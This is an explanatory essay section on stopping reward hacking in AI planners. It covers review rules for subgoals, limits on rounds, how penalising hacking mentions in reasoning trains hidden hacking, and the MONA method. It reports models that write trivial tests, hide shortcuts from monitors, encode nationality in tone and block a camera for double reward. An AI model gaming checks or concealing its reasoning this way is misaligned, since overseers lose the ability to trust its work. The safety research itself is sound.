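A planner can make its subgoals easier only if it can change what counts as completing them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a very similar case by training Gemini 1.5 Flash to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem.

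With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, including sets in which every test had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on the researchers' tests.

A planner shouldn't be able to loosen its subgoals without review. In Wahi's system, one model diagnoses a failure, a second drafts a change, a third reviews it, and only the coordinating agent can apply it. A planner could be free to add steps such as "open the microwave" but need approval to delete a subgoal or change its completion test. It would then need approval to replace "heat the egg" with "put the egg in the microwave".

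This rule catches subgoals that get easier over time, but not a list that was too easy from the start. How well it works also depends on the reviewer. A reviewer that is another language model reads text that the planner has written to win its approval. A strict reviewer may block useful changes, such as splitting a subgoal into parts that the executor can manage. Nobody has yet tested the rule on a planner that revises its own subgoals.

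### A limit on rounds

Each extra round gives a faulty checker another chance to accept a bad plan and gives the planner more information about which plans the checker accepts. Wahi therefore allows a model three tries at a change, and then the system restores the last working version.

In one of Park and Choi's self-approved runs, the first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added customer praise and an email field to the landing page, and sign-ups fell to 91. A limit of three rounds would have avoided the loss, but nobody could have known that from the agent's own reports.

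A fixed limit on rounds doesn't prevent a shortcut in the first round, and it can cut off legitimate progress. In the same pilot, the evaluator with access to real results used all six rounds without getting worse. Where a reliable outside score exists, keeping the best-scoring version protects the result better than stopping early, so the limit matters most when there is no such score.

### Why rewarding what a planner writes can hide its behaviour

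Another way to catch shortcuts is to read the planner's text. However, penalising text that mentions a shortcut can train the planner to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The model used terms related to hacking 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

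Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

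If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. By a rough calculation from these figures, the unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46, while the openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted hacking terms would have seen a large improvement even though the model took more shortcuts than before.

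OpenAI had studied the same method in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025). Including a monitor's assessment of the model's reasoning in the reward made agents more capable and better behaved when the optimisation was light. The models learned to hide their intentions when the optimisation was strong enough, as the commentary *The Most Forbidden Technique* explains.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive behind this. In the simplest case, breaking a rule earns an extra reward g, a monitor notices with probability d, and the penalty is c. Breaking the rule then pays whenever

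g > d · c

If a violation adds 2 to the reward and the penalty for a detected violation is 10, violations raise the expected reward as long as the monitor detects less than 20 percent of them. Training can therefore favour violations that the monitor is less likely to detect. Baum argues, on theoretical rather than experimental grounds, that similar incentives can produce reasoning that justifies a violation even when nobody scores the reasoning.

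A model's written reasoning can be misleading even when it isn't part of the reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on open models trained with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. The models learned to hack the reward while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly.

The experiments concerned reasoning, so applying these results to written plans is an inference. A plan has to tell the executor what to do, so a separate executor that follows it literally won't take a shortcut that the plan leaves out. If the same model plans and executes, it could write "heat the egg" and then take the shortcut anyway. The safer design is to read plans for warning signs but base rewards on results. Even if the planner is frozen, a judge that keeps rejecting plans for mentioning a shortcut may end up selecting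 plans that don't mention it.

### MONA: no credit from later steps

*MONA* stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It is a training method for preventing hacks that take several steps, even when nobody can recognise them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow, so an early step that makes a later check easier to fool becomes more likely. MONA trains each action only on

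r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must not use the actual outcome. The optimisation is short-sighted, or myopic, but the approval looks ahead.

Suppose an egg planner first writes a completion test for "heat the egg", and the executor then tries to pass it. The numbers here are invented:

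| Completion test | Overseer's approval | Average reward for passing it later | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The egg is at least 70 degrees | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| The egg has been in the microwave | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the weak test because it is easy to pass, while MONA favours the strict one. Unlike potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, MONA is meant to change what the planner learns.

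Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

- **Writing tests.** MONA scored lower on the tests that the model wrote, but its programs did better on the researchers' own tests.
- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, although the data were built so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions.
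- **A blocked camera.** An agent in a grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it saw a box fall in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes for a double reward. MONA's agent pushed in one.

In the grid world, noisy approval from the overseer still allowed good performance without hacking, provided that training looked a suitable number of steps ahead. But the approval had to be independent of outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, which the summary could also influence, the hidden signals returned.

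MONA doesn't stop a hack that fits into a single step, such as a program that contains the expected test answers. The planner can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

The main drawback of MONA is that agents generally earn less measured reward than they would with ordinary training. They also won't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They advise against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring, and present it as preparation for much more capable systems.

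MONA's restriction conflicts with LaMer, which gives early attempts credit for later success so that a planner learns to explore. Under MONA, a robot that spends its first attempt looking around the kitchen would earn credit only if the overseer judged that useful. Nobody has compared the two methods on planners.

Later work on MONA is still limited. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the published data from the camera task. A neural network with ordinary training hacked in 91.5 percent of attempts. With MONA and approval from a perfect overseer, it never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. With the best version of this overseer, the agent did not hack, but it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time.

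That agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath attributes its failures to too little training. This also makes it less encouraging that the agent did not block the camera, because an agent that can barely push a box into a hole may not have learned how.
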